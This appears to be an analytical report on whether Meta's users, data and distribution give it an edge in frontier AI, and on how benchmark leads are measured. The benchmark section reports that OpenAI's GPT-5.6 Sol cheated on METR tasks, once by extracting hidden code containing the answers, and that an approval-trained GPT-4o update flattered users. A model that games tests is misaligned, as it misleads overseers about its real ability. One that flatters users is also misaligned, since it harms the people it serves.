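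Companies' behavior in 2026 fits the first view better so far. They competed harder for leading researchers, and Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly returned to OpenAI specifically to work on AI that improves AI. But high pay is weak evidence about the longer run. A company that expected to need human researchers for only two more years might pay even more for them now, to come out of those years ahead of its rivals. Axios reports that some researchers also think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running short, and worry about losing bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work.

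If AI eventually supplies the judgment as well, hiring will matter much less, and a company's research will depend mainly on its best internal model and the compute to run it. That would remove the main reason a talent advantage is hard to keep, which is that researchers can leave for a competitor, and it could allow the leading developer to pull further ahead. The company with the strongest model at that point would be in the best position, whether or not it had hired the most famous researchers.

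## Data and distribution: whether billions of users help

Meta's users are harder for competitors to win over than its researchers. Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that 3.64 billion people use the company's apps each day. What these people write and do may be useful as training data, and they are also potential customers for a model that already exists. The evidence for the second advantage is much stronger than for the first, though people often treat the two as one.

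### Kinds of training data

Developers begin with public text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Any well-funded company can collect most of it, although many publishers now block automated collection and some have sued. Companies differ more in how well they select and clean the text. Patel and Han used public datasets when they found a 12-fold gain from better data, so a company with no users could have had the same gain.

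Other data is private, and its owner may license it. Reddit sells Google access to its users' posts, reportedly for $60 million a year, and also has an agreement with OpenAI. Meta keeps its two decades of posts, photographs and videos for itself. Everyday posts such as birthday greetings do little to help a model learn to prove theorems or write software. The photographs and videos may be more useful, especially for models that have to understand the physical world, but Google also has videos from YouTube.

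People also produce data by using AI. A developer can record what users ask, which answers they approve of, where they correct the model and when they give up. Only a company with users gets these records, but all the leading developers have users.

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from training on tasks made for that purpose. Doctors, lawyers and programmers write problems and marking schemes, models generate more of them, and software checks the answers, for example by running the code. A company needs money, experts and compute to do this, but it doesn't need billions of users. Meta owns part of Scale AI, a large supplier of such work, but within days of the deal, Google, one of Scale's biggest customers, was reportedly planning to switch to other suppliers.

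Meta has already trained Llama 4 partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with Meta AI, according to the model's documentation. That data may have helped, but the model still disappointed because the data didn't make up for weaknesses in the rest of Meta's process.

### The feedback loop from users to a better product

The usual argument is that a data advantage reinforces itself. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customers, and distinguishes two forms of learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools its customers' data to improve the product for everyone, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. In within-user learning, the product improves for each person as they use it, so they use it more.

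Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, relies heavily on what it learns about each user. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that the newest Muse models have an "Active Memory" that keeps important facts about a user and retrieves them when a new task needs them. A user who has spent months teaching an agent about their family and finances has a reason to stay, even if a rival's model is somewhat better. But the memory doesn't make the underlying model more capable. It may also be fairly easy to move, since a user can ask one assistant to write down what it knows, then give that to another. Anthropic already offers a tool for this.

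Both kinds of learning differ from an ordinary network effect. WhatsApp is useful because a person's friends are on it, and anyone who leaves loses contact with them, whether or not WhatsApp has learned anything. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that the effects of learning from data are usually weaker than network effects and less likely to lock customers in. Zuckerberg also hopes for a true network effect, and told investors that billions of Muse agents would get more done by working together. That would favour Meta if the agents could work only with one another, but much less if they could work equally well with agents from Google or OpenAI.

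Hagiu and Wright think most executives and investors overrate the loop. They write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright (2021) explain seven factors that determine whether the advantage lasts. The second column below tentatively applies them to AI assistants.

| Factor | AI assistants |
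|---|---|
| How much customer data adds to the product's basic value | Little for general ability, which comes mostly from other data; more for personal features |
| How soon more data stops helping | Soon for common requests, later for rare ones |
| How fast the data goes out of date | Quite fast, since a new model makes different mistakes from the old one |
| Whether rivals can get equivalent data | They can't get Meta's, but they have their own |
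| Whether rivals can copy the resulting improvements | Often, in part through distillation |
| Whether one user's data helps that user or everyone | Corrections may help everyone, while memories help one person |
| How quickly the company can put the data to use | At once for memories, but only after more training for the model itself |

A start-up with no users would compare badly with Meta on this list, but OpenAI and Google would not, because they already have enough conversations to learn what ordinary users want. Meta would have a lasting advantage over them only if its second billion users taught it something the first billion hadn't.

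### Diminishing returns at Amazon

There is little public evidence on how much an AI company gains from additional users, but Amazon let researchers study a similar question in retail. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used the company's internal data to test whether more data improved its weekly sales forecasts. They measured the amount of data by the number of products in a category (N) and the number of weeks a product had been on sale (T).

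Statistical theory predicts diminishing returns to both the number of products (N) and the number of weeks of sales data (T). Bajari and colleagues write that the relative forecast error should fall at the rate 1/√N + 1/√T. Going from 25 weeks of sales to 100 cuts the second term from 0.20 to 0.10. Going from 100 weeks to 400 cuts it to 0.05, so the company has to collect 300 more weeks of data for half the improvement it got from the previous 75.

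The results matched the theory only for the length of a product's sales history. Forecasts improved as that history grew, with diminishing returns. Adding products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years in ways that neither the length of the history nor the number of products could explain, which suggests that new models and better technology contributed.

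Patrick Bajari was Amazon's chief economist and a vice president, and a very large company has an interest in the finding that size gives it little advantage. Sales forecasting is also a much narrower task than answering questions. A language model can use what it learns about one subject in another, so the finding that data on more products did little to improve forecasts may not apply to it. The diminishing returns probably do apply, since scaling laws for language models also show them.

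### When user approval made a model worse

More data helps only if it measures the right thing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company released it.

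About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so OpenAI had plenty of feedback. More ratings give a more precise estimate of what people approve of, but people often approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this systematic error.

The problem should get worse as models become more capable. Most people can't judge a proof in advanced mathematics or a plan for a drug trial, so their approval is very weak evidence that either is correct. A company that wants to build superintelligence needs another way to check its models' answers, and having more users doesn't provide one.

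Agents may supply better data than chatbots because their actions have observable results. Code runs or fails, and a customer keeps a purchase or returns it. This is probably the best argument that Meta's users could help it build stronger models. But OpenAI and Anthropic also run agents, and many of their customers are professional programmers, whose work is closer to the difficult tasks AI developers compete on.

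### Legal limits and privacy promises

Meta can't train on everything it stores. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relies on its "legitimate interests", which lets it use the data without asking each person for consent, provided people can object. It postponed training on Europeans' posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, and started in late May 2025 after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. It uses adults' public posts and comments and their exchanges with Meta AI, and says it leaves out private messages. European law delayed the training by about a year and limited the data Meta could use, but didn't prevent it.

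The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that train on improperly obtained data. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition algorithms and the photographs used to develop them.

Meta's privacy promises may limit what it can train on more than the law does. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and Meta plans similar protection for Muse in the private mode Zuckerberg promised in August. People may be more willing to connect their email and bank accounts if they trust that protection. But Meta can't train on conversations it can't read, so keeping the promise would reduce how much its users contribute to the next model.

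### Teece on who profits from an invention

The value of users as customers doesn't depend on any of this. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less from an invention than companies that copy it. He answered that an invention needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales channels and repair services, before it makes money. If the invention is easy to copy and the assets are not, whoever owns the assets can end up with most of the profit.

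One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and brought to the American market in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and competitors such as General Electric already had people to provide them. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business soon afterwards.

Teece's argument implies that Meta could do very well from AI without having the best model, but it fits poorly with the idea that only Meta can deliver superintelligence. Distribution decides who profits when several companies can make roughly the same product. Meta's apps are therefore worth more if frontier models are easy to match, but in that case other companies can build them too. If one company had a model that nobody could match, the owners of sales channels would compete to carry it.

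Apple's deals with Google show how valuable access to customers can be to a company without a leading model. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base new versions of its Siri assistant on Google's Gemini models, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. In 2022 Google had paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The payments buy different things, since search advertising earns money immediately, but Google paid far more for access to Apple's customers than Apple reportedly agreed to pay for a frontier model.

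### How people took up Muse

Muse is the most direct test so far of what Meta's reach can do for an AI product. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced it on 8 September as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Downloads started slowly, reaching about 83,000 on iPhones in the United States by 11 September (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). A week later, Muse had passed ChatGPT to become the country's top free iPhone app (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*).

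Meta’s Muse app had more than 5 million downloads by the start of October. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that only 23 apps had ever matched that uptake. Downloads can overstate use, but The Information’s *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter used it on any given day.

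That comes to around 2.5 million daily users, less than 0.1% of the number who use Meta's other apps. Muse was six weeks old and Meta's count covered two countries, so the percentage will probably rise a great deal. Still, a company can have billions of users for its other apps and far fewer for its AI agent.

Threads, Meta's text-based social network, launched in July 2023 and grew much faster. People could join with their Instagram accounts, and 100 million did within five days, but many soon stopped using it. Muse takes more effort to use, because people have to trust it with their accounts and think of something for it to do. Even so, Meta reports that the share who use it daily is more than twice what Threads had at the start. Reach seems to be very good for getting people to try a product, but whether they stay depends more on the product itself. Threads eventually recovered and now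 has more monthly users than X, so reach can also give a company time to improve.

Nobody outside Meta can tell how many people found Muse through Facebook or Instagram and how many would have downloaded it anyway. Growth was slow at first and then rapid, which could mean that users recommended it to one another or that Meta began to promote it more.

Usage of Meta AI, the older assistant, provides some evidence of how much the model affects adoption. Meta says that use per person has more than doubled since April 2026, when it began rolling out its new models. The apps had the same reach before April, so better models are a plausible reason for the increase, although Meta may have improved other features at the same time. Use was also low to begin with. In a panel of American users, Apptopia (2026) found that people spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the Meta AI app and about 22 minutes in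 ChatGPT, though this leaves out people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

### Channels that other companies control

An AI agent needs access to other companies' shops, calendars and bank accounts to be useful, and some of those companies sell their own agents. This is a reason to doubt the claim that Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, made to Forlini that "no gatekeeper" could prevent Meta from succeeding in consumer AI. Shopping is the most common use of Meta's agent, Muse. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average, but Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked it.

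Most people also reach Meta's apps through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, which helps explain why Zuckerberg's memo mentioned glasses. In October Meta said Muse would come to its glasses the following month. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban and Oakley models, reported selling more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. Those sales give Meta a lead in a new market, but phone makers sell over a billion devices a year. Glasses could become an important channel if people start to prefer them to phones, but there is no sign yet of that happening on a large scale.

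### Google, Microsoft and the companies without a network

Google has at least as strong a case as Meta and, like Meta and SpaceX, has called itself "uniquely positioned". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that it was uniquely positioned "to lead in the era of AI" because of its "full stack", meaning that it makes the chips, the models and the products (Pichai, 2024). At the time, Google had seven products with more than 2 billion monthly users each, while the Gemini app had about 90 million.

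Adoption of Gemini came later. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) records 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and more than 650 million that autumn. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) puts the figure at 950 million by mid-2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that it has since passed a billion. Google's reach hardly changed over those two years, but its models improved greatly. Google credited one image generator, Nano Banana, with bringing 23 million new people to the app. Many others use Google's models without opening Gemini, through AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, describes as part of Search.

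Microsoft has had more trouble turning existing customers into AI customers. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Businesses were paying for about 450 million subscriptions to the software itself, so about 3% of those included the assistant. Copilot costs extra, so this is a harder test of distribution than a free app would be. Copilot also runs largely on models from OpenAI and, since 2025, Anthropic, so Microsoft can deliver frontier AI to offices around the world without having built it.

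OpenAI built the largest AI service without owning a social network, a phone system or a search engine. ChatGPT launched as a website in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Gemini had 650 million monthly users at about the same time, but a monthly count includes many people who use an app too rarely to appear in a weekly one. ChatGPT was early and free, and for a time it had no comparable competitor. A later entrant would find that harder to repeat, and Meta's network may matter more now than it would have in 2022.

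Anthropic has grown without a mass consumer product. It put its annualised revenue, the most recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year and more than $30 billion in April 2026. Most of this comes from businesses and programmers, to whom it sells directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In Teece's terms, it rents part of its distribution. This works well for customers who compare models carefully and can switch by changing a line of code, but it would be a much harder way to reach 2 billion people who want a free assistant on WhatsApp.

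### From customers back to a better model

Distribution can indirectly help a company build a model by spreading the one-off cost of training over more customers. A model that costs $10 billion to develop costs $1,000 per user with 10 million users and $10 per user with a billion. But Zuckerberg has said that Muse also takes a lot of compute to run. Meta hopes to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to have enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. Until then, Meta's other businesses will have to cover the shortfall.

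Mark Zuckerberg thinks Muse will eventually bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, which already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Basic use would be free, with businesses paying a fee on purchases, and more capable versions would cost $20 or $100 a month. OpenAI announced a competing agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse came out, so Meta may not be able to charge as much as it hopes.

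In October 2026 Zuckerberg called Meta "the best positioned company to pursue this strategy", meaning expanding Muse to billions of people and paying for it from the core business. This is easier to defend than the 2025 memo, though Google could say much the same about Gemini. The claim is about delivering AI, and Meta's apps are good evidence for it, but they are poor evidence about who can build the AI. Meta had billions of users both when Llama 4 disappointed and when its models caught up in 2026, so something else must explain the improvement.

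## How a capability lead is measured

How close Meta's models came to the best in 2026 depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis averages a model's scores on a fixed set of tests. Epoch AI estimates a model's general ability from whichever test results are available. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. These methods sometimes rank different companies first. None directly gives a lead in months, which is needed to judge how long a rival would take to catch up.

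### A weighted average of tests

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how the firm calculates version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The firm runs each model on nine tests, multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds up the weighted results.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 15% |
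| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate tasks in business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
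| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making any up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard academic questions | 10% |

A model that beats its rival by 10 percentage points on GDP.pdf gains half a point on the index, while the same lead on FrontierCode adds a point and a half. The weights reflect the firm's judgement of what matters, and someone choosing a model for other work could reasonably prefer different ones. The index covers mainly English text, and the firm measures images, speech and other languages separately.

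Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and second on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at its two highest settings, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks third at its highest setting.

### One scale for models and tests

A simple average stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%, and it can't fairly compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by estimating how difficult each test is as well as how capable each model is. It assumes that they are related like this:

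expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. With a slope of 0.1, for example, models with capabilities of 150 and 160 should score 50% and 73% on a test of difficulty 150, but 95% and 98% on a test of difficulty 120, so the easier test barely distinguishes them.

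Epoch AI estimates these values together by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores from many tests, 41 of them by June 2026. A model is rated more capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test is rated more difficult if capable models do badly on it. These ratings depend on each other, but they can be estimated together because the results overlap. For example, if models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, Epoch AI can compare A with C even though they have no test in common.

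The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results from at least four tests to get a score, and a specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its field. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, but Epoch AI keeps full rights over the index.

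In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on one index, the ECI. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Five days later, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that both had 53 points. That month, either OpenAI or Anthropic could have cited a reputable index to say it was ahead.

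### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is 50%.

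A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

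METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the length of task a model should complete four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
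| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |

Anthropic leads at both the 50% and 80% reliability levels, but the ranking below first place depends on which level is used. Opus 4.6's time horizon is nearly twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50%, but shorter at 80%.

METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The table omits every model that now leads the other two indexes.

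Cheating has made the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

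### From a score gap to a time lag

The simplest way to express a lead in months is to find when the leader first had a model as good as its rival's latest. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave Meta's model of that name 51 points in July 2026, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in March, so Meta reached that level about four months later.

Meta may have been further behind the frontier than that, because another model could have reached the same level before March. The lag can also be calculated only after the trailing company catches up. Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points in July, and nobody could know then how long Meta would take to match it. Models with the same score can also differ in other ways, such as cost. Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in these tests, while GPT-5.4 cost $0.89.

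If the follower hasn't matched any of the leader's recent models, one can estimate the lead in time by dividing the score gap by the usual pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was therefore equivalent to about 2/14 of a year, or less than two months.

METR's horizons double about every 129 days on its current estimate, so the lag in days is 129 × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon). For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the ratio is 12.0 to 5.7, which gives a lag of about 139 days. OpenAI's model therefore appears to be four and a half months behind an Anthropic model that came out before it, but the ranges for the two horizons overlap so much that the real lag could be close to zero. The formula is almost useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result changes by more than a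 year and a half depending on how cheating is counted.

### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

*Muse Spark* (2026), published by Artificial Analysis in April, gave Meta's first Muse model 52 points. By July, the firm listed the same model at 43 and the newer Muse Spark 1.1 at 51. The new model scored eight points higher on the same scale, but comparing its score with the April figure would wrongly suggest that Meta had gone slightly backwards in three months.

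The scores changed even more in September. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Eight days later the model's score was 53, after the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy for the best models, and added two harder tests. Version 5.0 raised some scores. GPT-6 Astra had 53 points in September and has 57 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Adding a constant to old scores therefore doesn't convert them into new ones.

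Fixed thresholds also lose their meaning when the index is revised. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly passed Artificial Analysis' 50-point threshold for a frontier model. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, scores only 37 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, which uses version 5.0 of the index, but the lower score doesn't mean Meta's models got worse.

A time lag between two models is valid only if both were scored on the same version, which requires the testing firm to rescore older models. The ECI largely avoids this problem because Epoch AI can add a test without changing what the scale means, though scores may shift slightly when it refits the data. METR also revises its figures. It first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake.

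### How a ranking can mislead

A company can often change a reader's impression just by choosing which benchmarks to report. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 ranked third among the models Artificial Analysis had tested on SciCode, a scientific programming test. It was one point behind Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, but five points behind on the whole index. An announcement that mentioned only the SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam results would have been accurate but would have made Meta look closer to the front than it was.

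A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the questions or something very similar. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which could have appeared in its training data. Some of the drop may have come from harder problems, but its size is still a reason to suspect that training data raised the first score.

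Testers can protect themselves by keeping questions or answers secret. Private tests made up 20% of the Artificial Analysis index before September, 40% after a change that month, and 60% in version 5.0. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and testers still have to send the questions to the company whose model they are testing. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on that model because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

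Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a company submitting a special version for testing. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the user-voting site now called Arena, which was enough for second place. Meta noted in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". It had tuned this version for conversation and did not release it. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules.

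Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had left Meta after disagreeing with its direction, so he wasn't neutral, though the remark also reflected badly on a company where he had held a senior post.

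*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the problem went beyond one model. LMArena let some large developers test many private versions and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This inflates scores even if nobody tunes a model for the test. If 27 equally good versions are scored with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or 20 points if the standard deviation is 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. LMArena also argued that testing before release helps developers find the version people prefer. That may be true, but the published score will still be too high unless the site tests the chosen version again.

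In 2026, the public version of Claude Fable 5 could do less than the underlying model, because Anthropic's safety filters refused questions that seemed to involve dangerous knowledge or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, which included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, calculated scores with and without Opus 4.8's answers. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93% and ranked second with those answers included, but scored 56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The lower score is more relevant to a biologist who wants to use the model, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic can build. Outsiders couldn't test Claude Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

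Companies' best scores also reflect unequal spending. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on version 5.0 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, where a task takes about 19 minutes instead of three. That 14-point difference is larger than the 12-point gap between the leader and the best open-weight model in October. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so someone with a fixed budget would have had good reason to put OpenAI first.

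The software around a model can matter just as much. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in an unfamiliar environment. Astra scored 62.7% with the software the benchmark uses for every company's model, and nearly perfectly with software adapted for it.

Many leads are also too small to be meaningful. In September Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 52%. The test has only 66 tasks. If they are treated as a sample of similar work, each score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a different set of 66 tasks could easily have produced a tie. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's older model o3 at 147, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. If recent models have similar ranges, Astra's two-point lead on the ECI was uncertain, and a calculated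 lag of a month or two may not be real.

### Models that companies haven't released

Public rankings leave out models that companies use only internally. METR had some access to information about these models for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers the month to mid-March 2026. It estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours and judged that the best internal models probably had one of 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, the horizons were about one and a half hours for public models and three to four hours for internal ones. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, the internal models were at least 54 days ahead on the first measure and four to six months ahead at 80% reliability.

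That is about as long as the lag between Meta and OpenAI in the July example, so differences in release policy could create or hide a lead of that size. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day. If one releases its model after a month and the other after five months of safety tests, the second will appear to be four months behind. METR's estimates are for the whole industry, so they can't be used to correct a particular company's ranking.

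A company can use this uncertainty in its favour by hinting that it has something much better in the laboratory. Outsiders have little reason to give it credit for that, because its rivals probably have unreleased models too.

### Distance from superintelligence

None of the three measures has a point that marks superintelligence. A score of 100 on the Artificial Analysis index would mean perfect results on nine tests, most of which consist of work human experts can already do. The ECI has no upper limit, and Epoch AI says its absolute values are meaningless on their own. It can show that one model is 10 points more capable than another, but not how many points either model is from superintelligence.

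METR's hours seem easier to interpret because they refer to human work. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days from the 17.4 hours of April 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the second half of 2028. A model at that level would still complete only about half of such tasks. Nearly all of the tasks are in computing and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

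A test for superintelligence would need problems in nearly all intellectual fields that the best people can't solve, and a reliable way to check the answers. Mathematics comes closest, because software can verify a proof that no human has found. Nobody has an equivalent for business strategy, law or most of science, where checking an answer can take years. A company could therefore lead every current index by six months, with the same scores, whether superintelligence was one year away or twenty.

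## Whether a lead lasts, shrinks or grows

A six-month lead makes a company uniquely positioned only if its competitors can't catch up before it builds superintelligence. So far, developers with far less compute than the leaders have usually stayed within about nine months of them, and the leaders have often overtaken one another. Leads could become more valuable if AI takes over most AI research, because the company with the best model would then also have the best means of building the next one.

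### Two companies on the same path

If two companies improve in exactly the same way but one starts six months later, the follower always has the capability the leader had six months earlier. The time lag therefore stays at six months, however fast they improve. If capability rises by the same number of points each month, the gap in points also stays the same. If it rises by the same percentage each month, the gap in points grows, but the leader's capability remains the same multiple of the follower's.

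That multiple increases if the percentage growth rate itself goes up. In an extreme case, doubling capability also doubles its growth rate, as might happen if AI did all the work of building better AI. Capability then follows this formula, in arbitrary units:

capability = 1 / (months remaining)

The months count down to a date at which the formula gives infinite capability. No real system can reach that, so the formula must stop holding before that date. When the leader has 24 months left, the follower has 30, and the leader is 30/24 = 1.25 times as capable.

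| Months remaining for the leader | Months remaining for the follower | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 18 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| 3 | 9 | 3 times |
| 1 | 7 | 7 times |

In the last row, both companies would be telling the truth if the leader claimed to be pulling away and the follower claimed to be still only six months behind.

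The follower's lag changes only if the companies' inputs differ or knowledge passes between them. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, has less compute, and needs 15 months for the progress that the leader made in 12. Its lag grows to nine months after one year of the leader's progress, and to twelve after two. If the follower can instead copy what the leader learned and needs only nine months, the lag falls to three months after one year. Copying alone can't bring it to zero, because the follower has to see the leader's result and then train its own model, which Epoch AI assumes might take three months.

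### Changes of leader

OpenAI held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. According to the scores in Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, lost it to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and regained it with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. The lead therefore changed four times in under four months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also beat the record on 5 February, but OpenAI released a model with a slightly higher score the same day.

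The last three of those changes came from differences of about one point or less, well within the margin of error. They also depended on release dates. Two equally good companies that release models in alternate months will keep swapping places. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since AI agents became the main product, down from every 120 days in the preceding period, when reasoning models were new.

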